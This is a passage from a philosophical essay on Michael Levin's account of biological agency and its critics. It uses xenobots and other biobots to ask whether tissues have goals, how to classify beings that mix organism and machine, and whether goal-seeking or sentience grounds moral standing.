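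Their sharpest objection, which draws on the philosopher Samir Okasha, is that behaviour alone does not settle which goal a system has. If a goal is just a state that a system tends towards from many starting points, then dying and staying near the ground are goals of animals, because animals reliably do both. And if a stem cell dies without specialising, an observer could say either that it failed to reach its goal or that its goal was to die.

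Experiments can deal with some of these cases. A mouse on a high shelf with food and bedding does not try to get closer to the floor, and an animal saved from one disease does not look for another to die of. Disturbing a system rules out many goals that observation alone would allow, and Levin and Resnik insist that nobody can infer problem-solving from observation alone. But more than one goal may remain. A displaced jaw might be correcting its place in the whole face or only its distance from the nearest organ, and an experimenter would have to move the neighbouring organ too to find out which. Scientists face this sort of difficulty with most hypotheses, so I would not call it fatal, but a confident statement about a tissue's goal needs many more experiments than one about where the tissue ended up.

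DiFrisco and Gawne also object to treating simple systems as slightly cognitive. Birds evolved flight gradually, but saying that their wingless ancestors could fly a little explains nothing. Levin and Resnik offer a partial answer, though they do not cite DiFrisco and Gawne. They point out that ion channels, neurotransmitters and electrical connections between cells are all much older than brains, and that bacteria already use some of them to signal. This is a good reason to expect methods from neuroscience to work on other tissues, but less clearly a reason to use the word "cognition". Similarly, palaeontologists can use the feathers of some wingless dinosaurs to help explain flight without calling those dinosaurs fliers.

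Part of DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism does not apply to Levin. Levin and Resnik say that every goal-directed process has a physical mechanism and that their results will never conflict with molecular biology, whereas the criticism mainly targets people who hold that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, agrees that such claims would need a high standard of proof but thinks that DiFrisco and Gawne have chosen too broad a target.

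### Does a goal-seeker have to keep itself going?

Other critics would attribute goals to living things but not to thermostats. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, conclude that any agency a machine appears to have is that of the people who made it. In "Why TAME is lame", the biologist Johannes Jaeger attacks Levin's framework for blurring the difference between organisms and machines. *Generative models of living development* (2026) describes a related "organisational" account, on which a process has a purpose when it currently helps to maintain the organisation that produces and regulates it. On this account, a frog's heartbeat has a purpose because it helps keep the heart alive, but heating a room does not give a thermostat a purpose of its own, because the heat does not repair the thermostat.

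This position attributes goals to organisms without appealing to their evolutionary past, so it could in principle cover a biobot. But it excludes most machines, which make up much of the range that Clawson and Levin wanted to compare.

In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) use self-maintenance to test whether an entity is a candidate for having goals. They imagine removing the entity from its place and putting it down at random in its normal environment. It passes if it can maintain itself and reproduce for some time. Many cells pass, as do most whole organisms and many insect colonies. Genes, tissues and organs generally fail because they survive only when fitted into the right place in a larger system. Organoids, small organ-like structures grown from stem cells, fail because they need very particular laboratory conditions.

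The test assigns the goal to the whole tadpole rather than to its jaw, which fits poorly with an architecture that is supposed to have problem-solvers at every level. But Bourrat and Barron consider only survival and reproduction as goals, and a control loop can regulate something much narrower. A displaced jaw may have its normal position as a set point even though it would die outside the tadpole. I think their test is a good way to decide which things have an interest in staying alive, but less good for deciding which things correct errors.

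Bourrat and Barron allow biologists to speak of goals as shorthand even where nothing passes the test, as when a textbook says that the heart is for pumping blood. Such talk can suggest useful hypotheses, but it can also mislead. Biologists used to say that worker bees serve the queen, and this hid how much the workers control her. Bourrat and Barron accept part of Levin's complaint about "teleophobia", an unreasonable fear of goal talk, but they also warn against "teleophilia".

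Levin and Resnik's main defence is practical. They hold that a system has a goal whenever methods designed for goal-directed systems help people predict and control it. They add that molecular biologists can always explain a result afterwards, but that knowing the molecules did not lead anyone to the results Levin and Resnik describe. This is a fair reason to fund the approach but weaker evidence that it is true, since a mistaken idea can lead to a good experiment, and nobody knows what a laboratory with other ideas would have found. Levin and Resnik also accept that detecting agency depends on the observer's skill, so two laboratories could give the same biobot different scores. This is a serious defect in a common measure unless researchers treat each score as a minimum.

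Babcock and McShea propose an account of goals that depends less on the observer. They argue that a physical field directs a goal-seeking thing, and that the field is large enough to surround it and guide it back from wherever it strays. A bacterium swimming up a trail of food is inside such a field, and so is a cell in an embryo. An experimenter can look for the field, move it and see whether the behaviour follows, which answers the charge that biologists merely infer goals from outcomes. But this account puts the source of direction outside the thing directed, whereas Clawson and Levin need it to come from the system's own organisation. The two views are compatible in the case of a tadpole's displaced jaw, if the rest of the tadpole supplies the field. It is hard to say what the field would be for a xenobot alone in a dish.

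### Biobots as a test case

DiFrisco and Gawne say their opponents would have to identify goals that differ from those natural selection explains, and make different predictions based on them. Biobots are an obvious place to look for such goals, because selection never favoured any animal for being a xenobot or an anthrobot.

Nothing biobots have done so far clearly meets this demand. A xenobot closes its wounds, but so does frog skin, and it is easy to see why selection favoured that. Levin and Resnik cite the xenobots' replication as an example of novelty, a new way of reaching a goal when a frog's normal way is unavailable. That assumes replication is one of the xenobots' goals. An experimenter could check by removing the piles of loose cells as they form. If the xenobots are trying to make offspring, they should change what they do, but if they merely bump into cells, they should swim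 on as before.

The trained brain tissue comes closer. Selection explains why mouse neurons change with feedback, but mice were never selected for balancing a simulated pole, so a biologist has to mention the training to explain why the tissue balances one. This behaviour fits badly into DiFrisco and Gawne's two categories, because it is not an adaptation and nobody has shown that the tissue mentally represents a pole. It is not enough to support Clawson and Levin's argument either, because the experimenters supplied the goal.

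A better experiment would test whether xenobots can restore a new shape. Researchers could mould them into a form that frog tissue never takes and that a passive clump of cells would not settle into, such as a ring with one thick side. Once they had a version that held its shape when left alone, they would cut out part of the thick side. If xenobots have only the set points that frog cells evolved, they should close the wound and perhaps round up, but not regrow the thick side. If the new body has a set point of its own, it should rebuild the thick side in the right place, even after different injuries and with some of the usual means of repair blocked. Levin has already suggested that biologists register predictions about biobots in advance, and they could easily register this one.

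A defender of natural selection could explain a positive result by saying that selection had given frog cells a general capacity to restore whatever shape they are in, and that may be true. But a biologist would then have to examine a particular biobot to predict what it would rebuild, because its ancestors never had that shape.

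## How to classify and treat beings that fit no familiar kind

If a moulded xenobot did rebuild its thick side, knowing that its cells came from a frog would not have helped anyone predict it. The label "frog" would be accurate about its ancestry but little guide to its behaviour. Clawson and Levin think many familiar labels have this weakness. They write in their abstract that a cybernetic view of chimaeric morphogenesis can erase "artificial distinctions established by past limitations of technology and imagination". On this view, people firmly separated organisms from machines because nobody could yet build anything that belonged to both categories.

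The claim is closely related to the idea of natural kinds, though the abstract does not mention them. A natural kind is a class with a basis in nature, so knowing that something belongs to it supports predictions. Gold is the usual example. Every gold atom has 79 protons, and anyone who knows that a ring is pure gold can predict its density and melting point. "Things heavier than a cat" is not a natural kind, because membership predicts nothing but weight. In *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (2021), the roboticist Joshua Bongard and Levin had already used the phrase when they asked whether "fundamentally different natural kinds" exist among mixtures of life and technology, a question they left to future research.

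### Species without essences

Naturalists once commonly thought that all members of a species share an essence, as all gold does. Darwin made this hard to believe, since the members of a species vary and one species can gradually turn into another. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is a lineage, more like a family than a chemical element. A lump of metal with 79 protons in each atom would be gold even on another planet, but an animal there that looked exactly like a tiger would not be a tiger, because it would not descend from tigers.

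The philosopher Richard Boyd later proposed a looser idea of natural kinds, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together, and no single property is essential. Frogs, for example, tend to share a skin type, a skeleton and a way of breeding because they inherit similar genes and develop in similar ways.

Biologists and philosophers had largely given up the idea of fixed species essences long before anyone made a xenobot. Chimaeras raise a different difficulty, because they separate properties that normally occur together. Biologists can classify a mouse with a rat pancreas by the lineage of each cell, but a frogolotl, half frog and half axolotl, descends from two species and belongs to neither. Biologists already classify one similar case, the lichen, which is a partnership between a fungus and an alga or bacterium and by convention takes the name of its fungus.

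### Sorting a xenobot

| Criterion | What researchers know | Where it puts the xenobot |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | Its cells descend from frogs, but it has no xenobot ancestors | With frogs |
| Genome | Ordinary frog DNA | With frogs |
| Body form | Often a ball of skin with beating cilia, with no gut or brain | With simple swimming organisms, or with pieces of tissue |
| Manner of origin | People removed the cells, which then assembled themselves or were carved to a plan | Between tissue cultures and artefacts |
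| Problem-solving | It closes wounds, but nobody has shown that it learns or steers by its senses | Near healing tissue, for now |

Each row is useful for predicting something. A biologist can use the xenobot's genome to guess which drugs will stop its cilia, and its body form to work out how it will swim. From its origin, she can infer that no more will appear if the laboratories close. She will go wrong only if she relies on one row for predictions that depend on the others.

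We can also use Boyd's idea to ask whether xenobots are a kind of their own. Frog skin cells form a ciliated ball regardless of what pushes them together. This is a reason to treat self-assembled xenobots as a small natural kind, since something in the cells reliably keeps their properties together. The case is weaker for carved xenobots, because a person has to use forceps to produce their unusual combination of shape and muscle.

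The people who made xenobots don't agree on what xenobots are. In *Biological Robots*, Blackiston avoids the word "xenobot" and says that his designs are not organisms by any definition, while Kriegman treats "xenobot" and "reconfigurable organism" as synonyms. Blackiston prefers "biomachine", but only where someone has designed the movement or put it to use. He would call an unmodified ball of the same cells an animal cap. Two identical balls could therefore have different names because only one has been put to use, just as a pebble becomes a paperweight when someone uses it as one. The name is legitimate, but it describes a person's purpose for the ball and not the ball's abilities.

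### Organisms and machines

Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, argues that organisms serve their own purposes while machines serve someone else's. He later listed four further marks of a machine: it has a definite specification, its parts constrain one another, it is efficient, and people can stop it, take it apart and start it again. Bongard and Levin reply that modern machines often lack these marks. Engineers now use evolutionary algorithms, like the one that designed the first xenobots, to produce jet engines and robots, and the results can be as untidy and redundant as living things. No one can predict what a large neural network will do by inspecting its connections one at a time.

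Bongard and Levin propose placing each being on two scales, one running from evolved to designed and the other measuring autonomy. A being's parts can have different positions from the whole. For example, an evolved animal might contain engineered cells and belong to a swarm that also includes robots. They acknowledge one real difference between living bodies and machines at present, that living bodies have competent parts at every level and machines mostly do not, but they expect engineers to remove it.

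Clawson and Levin's definition of a machine causes them some trouble. It covers any system that extends an agent's power to change the world, provided that design or evolution produced it and that its parts are well removed from raw materials. They explicitly include domesticated animals, so a carthorse is both a machine and completely alive. This usage is coherent, but it means that "machine" and "organism" cannot be opposite ends of one scale.

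In a later essay, *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* (2025), Levin avoids this problem by giving up the idea that anything simply is a machine or an organism. He treats such words as proposals for how to deal with something. For example, treating a body as a mechanism works well for an orthopaedic surgeon but badly for a psychotherapist. In *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down* (2025), Levin and Watson similarly reject both a biology of mindless mechanisms and a strict division between machines and minds. They want one account that covers both the chemistry and the goals.

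The philosopher Robert Hanna accepts most of Bongard and Levin's argument but says that the conclusion does not follow. In *Organic Systems, Mechanical Systems, The Dependency of The Mechanical on The Organic* (2024), he points out that a hybrid presupposes two different things to combine. The existence of brass, for example, does not abolish the difference between copper and zinc. He is right, so the existence of cyborgs is not enough to show that there is no distinction between organisms and machines. His point is weaker against Bongard and Levin's other argument, that tests such as "evolved or designed?" give the wrong answer even for things that are not hybrids.

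Hanna's own distinction also has problems. He defines a mechanical system as, among other things, reversible in time and in thermodynamic equilibrium, which would exclude most working machines. A running petrol engine, for example, cannot turn exhaust back into petrol, and it reaches equilibrium only after someone switches it off.

Levin also argues that minds develop gradually, since every person was once a single cell and nobody can name the moment when chemistry became a mind. This shows that the boundary is blurred, but a blurred boundary can still separate clear cases, just as day and night are distinct although nobody can name the minute when one becomes the other. Levin also recognises distinct types of agent along his spectrum and compares them to the elements in the periodic table. That comparison supports his opponents better, because elements are discrete and none lies between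 carbon and nitrogen.

Levin and his critics disagree about less than the titles suggest. When pressed, some of those who deny that living things are machines say only that life is unlike the machines people have built so far. Levin largely agrees, but adds that this will not stay true for long.

Coyne (2019), in *The Ethics and Ontology of Synthetic Biology*, distinguishes organisms from machines but allows for cases in between. Following Aristotle and the philosopher Hans Jonas, he says that an organism's purposes originate in the organism, while a machine's come from its designer. He points to metabolism as evidence. A frog rebuilds itself out of what it eats, whereas the petrol a car burns never becomes part of the car. On his view, synthetic organisms have purposes of both sorts, as do farm animals and genetically modified crops to a lesser degree. One researcher quoted in *What is (synthetic)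 life?* had a similar intuition and called such creations synthetic systems with "a natural character".

Coyne's scale sensibly distinguishes the two types of xenobot, since a carved one owes more to outside purposes than one that assembled itself. Its application to the xenobot as a whole is less clear, because the cells metabolise the food stored inside them but the xenobot itself does not feed. Coyne was thinking of organisms with engineered genes, and his account would need a further test of when a group of living cells counts as one living thing.

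### Shared terms or a map

One practical response is to agree on terms for intelligent systems, as Brett Kagan and sixteen co-authors, including Levin and Bongard, urged in *Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems* (2024). Kagan had good reason to want this, since his team's use of "sentience" for neurons playing Pong had provoked a public protest. Agreed definitions would prevent disputes of that type, but researchers would still have to determine whether a particular culture of neurons met them.

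*Cognition spaces*, by Ricard Solé, Levin and four co-authors, places systems on three maps instead of sorting them into classes. The first map mostly covers systems without brains, such as slime moulds and xenobots, and compares their spatial, computational and developmental complexity. The second compares animals and robots by computational complexity, agency and how strongly individuals interact. The third covers humans paired with AI systems.

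A map lets people compare a strange new being with its neighbours without first assigning it to a category. But positions on the map are relative judgements, and the distances between points have no fixed meaning. The axes of the third map even differ between the text, which uses the human's control over the interaction, and the caption, which uses the human's cognitive complexity instead. Researchers would have to agree on what the axes mean before they could check one another's placements, so the map depends on the sort of agreement Kagan's group asked for.

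Solé and his co-authors do offer a formula for agency. Let *V* be how far a system is from breaking down, *π* its rule for choosing actions, and *J* the total *V* it can expect between now and some later time *T*:

J(π) = expected value of ∫₀ᵀ V dt

agency = |∂J/∂π|

Agency is therefore high when a system's choices make a large difference to its own survival. A hungry fox scores high, while a thermostat scores close to zero because it will survive whether or not it heats the room. Levin says elsewhere that thermostats have "nano-goals", which is compatible with this low score if a system can have a goal without its survival depending on what it does.

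### Who deserves consideration

Putting a being on a map does not settle how to treat it. In *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI* (2024), Levin says that people have traditionally decided this by asking what a being looks like, what it is made of, and where it came from, and he thinks all three questions now fail.

He argues against judging beings by what they are made of by asking readers to imagine finding cogs under their own skin. They should conclude that cogs can support a mind, not that they themselves have no feelings. He argues against judging beings by their origin by imagining an eloquent, likeable visitor from space who is shiny and metallic and may have been made by other minds. It would be odd to wait for proof of natural ancestry before deciding whether the visitor mattered. Parents of children conceived by IVF know that help from a laboratory makes no moral difference.

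These examples are persuasive about what makes a being matter, but they do not show that composition and origin are useless as evidence. The person with cogs under her skin knows directly that she has feelings. Everyone else has to go by her behaviour, and a being's origin affects how far its behaviour can be trusted. A language model trained on human writing, for example, can describe loneliness convincingly whether or not it has ever felt lonely.

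Levin would replace the old questions with experiments on how a being responds. He arranges systems by "persuadability." A clock needs rewiring, a thermostat needs a new setting, a dog can learn from rewards, and a person can respond to reasons. In his talk *ethics and the new biology*, he shows a squirrel apparently staging an accident for human onlookers. He says people see at once that the squirrel has preferences, because it acts on their scale of space and time. He thinks they overlook minds that work at other scales.

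A being's persuadability helps people work out how to influence it, but they could use that knowledge to exploit it. Levin adds the moral condition that a relationship should benefit both sides. The same condition appears in his word "synthbiosis", which he defines in *The Space Of Possible Minds* (2024) as the search for mutually beneficial relationships between radically different beings that are evolving together. To apply this condition, people have to know whether the other party can benefit at all. Coyne borrows the philosopher Paul Taylor's example of building a shelter to keep a pile of sand dry. The shelter may benefit a builder who needs dry sand, but it doesn't benefit the sand.

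For Coyne, a synthetic organism differs from the sand because, once alive, it acts to stay alive, so things can go better or worse for it. He does not think this requires feeling, and he says it leaves open how much the organism counts morally. His main ethical objection is to making such organisms at all, which he thinks embodies a drive to master life instead of appreciating it as a gift. Levin could answer that biobot makers leave more to the cells than genetic engineers do. But a maker who uses the cells' own tendencies to get them to build what she wants has arguably mastered them more completely.

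Ethicists had argued about mixed beings for years before xenobots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two arguments against creating them. The "unnaturalness" argument objects to chimaeras that cross species boundaries, and it loses some of its force if species have no essences. The "moral confusion" argument is that beings neither clearly human nor clearly non-human would undermine valuable social practices. The absence of essences doesn't weaken this argument, since practices can be valuable even if people invented the categories behind them. Clawson and Levin predict a similar upheaval, but Levin welcomes it in later essays.

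### What Levin says about AI

Clawson and Levin's abstract mentions robotics and ethics but not language models, which Levin discusses in later work. In *The Space Of Possible Minds* he says he is not claiming that the popular AI systems of the time had anything like a human mind, or that they used the principles behind agency in living things. He contrasts the layered competence of bodies with the "flat" architecture of AI, whose parts are reliable but have little agency. A few months later he said it was too early to say where any given AI belongs on the spectrum of minds. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, but his contrast concerns how AI systems are built, so better performance alone would not remove it.

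Critics of language models often cite the models' errors and fabrications as evidence that they shuffle symbols without understanding. Levin replies that children also babble, copy patterns of speech and talk confidently about things they have never experienced. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks such mistakes rule out understanding, but it is no reason to think that a language model is developing as a child does, since a child also has a body to look after.

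Levin's larger aim is to move attention away from current AI. The full title of his 2025 paper is *Artificial Intelligences: A Bridge Toward Diverse Intelligence and Humanity's Future*, and in his essays he describes AI as one part of a much wider problem that includes cyborgs, hybrots and cells. *Cognition spaces*, by Solé, Levin and their co-authors, maps artificial systems at high computational complexity and low agency, on the grounds that people can copy, pause and restart them without loss and choose their objectives.

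### The thermostat again

Many philosophers, including Peter Singer, hold that only sentient beings, those capable of felt experience, have moral standing. On this view a thermostat has no standing, since it presumably feels nothing. If goal-seeking were enough for moral standing, a thermostat set to 20 °C would have an interest in keeping the room at that temperature, and opening a window would go against that interest.

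Even if we accept this and treat the thermostat's interest as tiny, tiny interests add up. A human body contains tens of trillions of cells that regulate their own chemistry, and a course of antibiotics kills enormous numbers of bacteria. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, find a related problem in three recent books on animals and AI. They argue that the books' general principles could give human interests very low priority, although the measures the books propose are fairly conservative. Levin says that compassion will not run out if people extend it to more beings, but even if he is right, money and hospital beds are limited.

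Levin has a better reply to the thermostat objection. For him, saying that a thermostat has nano-goals mainly means that people should control it with the dial. He explains human moral worth by much more than goals. Humans have many levels of competent parts that interpret unreliable information when life or death is at stake, and a thermostat has none of this. The reply works, but it requires Levin to accept that goal-seeking alone does not give a being moral standing.

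He could also ask those who defend sentience as the standard how they would detect it. He says nobody knows why brains produce experience, so nobody can be confident that other things do not. This is a strong objection to ruling beings out because of their material, but a weaker reason to make goal-seeking the test instead. In one of the three books, the philosopher Jonathan Birch keeps sentience as the standard and asks for precautions in proportion to the risk wherever sentience is a realistic possibility.

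Using agency instead could also exclude beings that plainly matter. A paralysed patient in intensive care may be in severe pain while machines and nurses keep her alive. Her choices make almost no difference to her survival, so she would score near zero on the formula in *Cognition spaces*. Solé and his co-authors did not propose the formula as a measure of moral standing, and this case is a good reason not to use it as one.

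The two standards would also lead people to different laboratories. Someone worried about sentience would look first at cultured brain tissue and neurobots, because neurons are the only cells known to take part in producing experience. Someone who went by goal-seeking might start with a xenobot that had rebuilt its thick side after being cut. That regrowth would be good evidence for Clawson and Levin's way of comparing beings, but it would not show whether the xenobot had felt pain.
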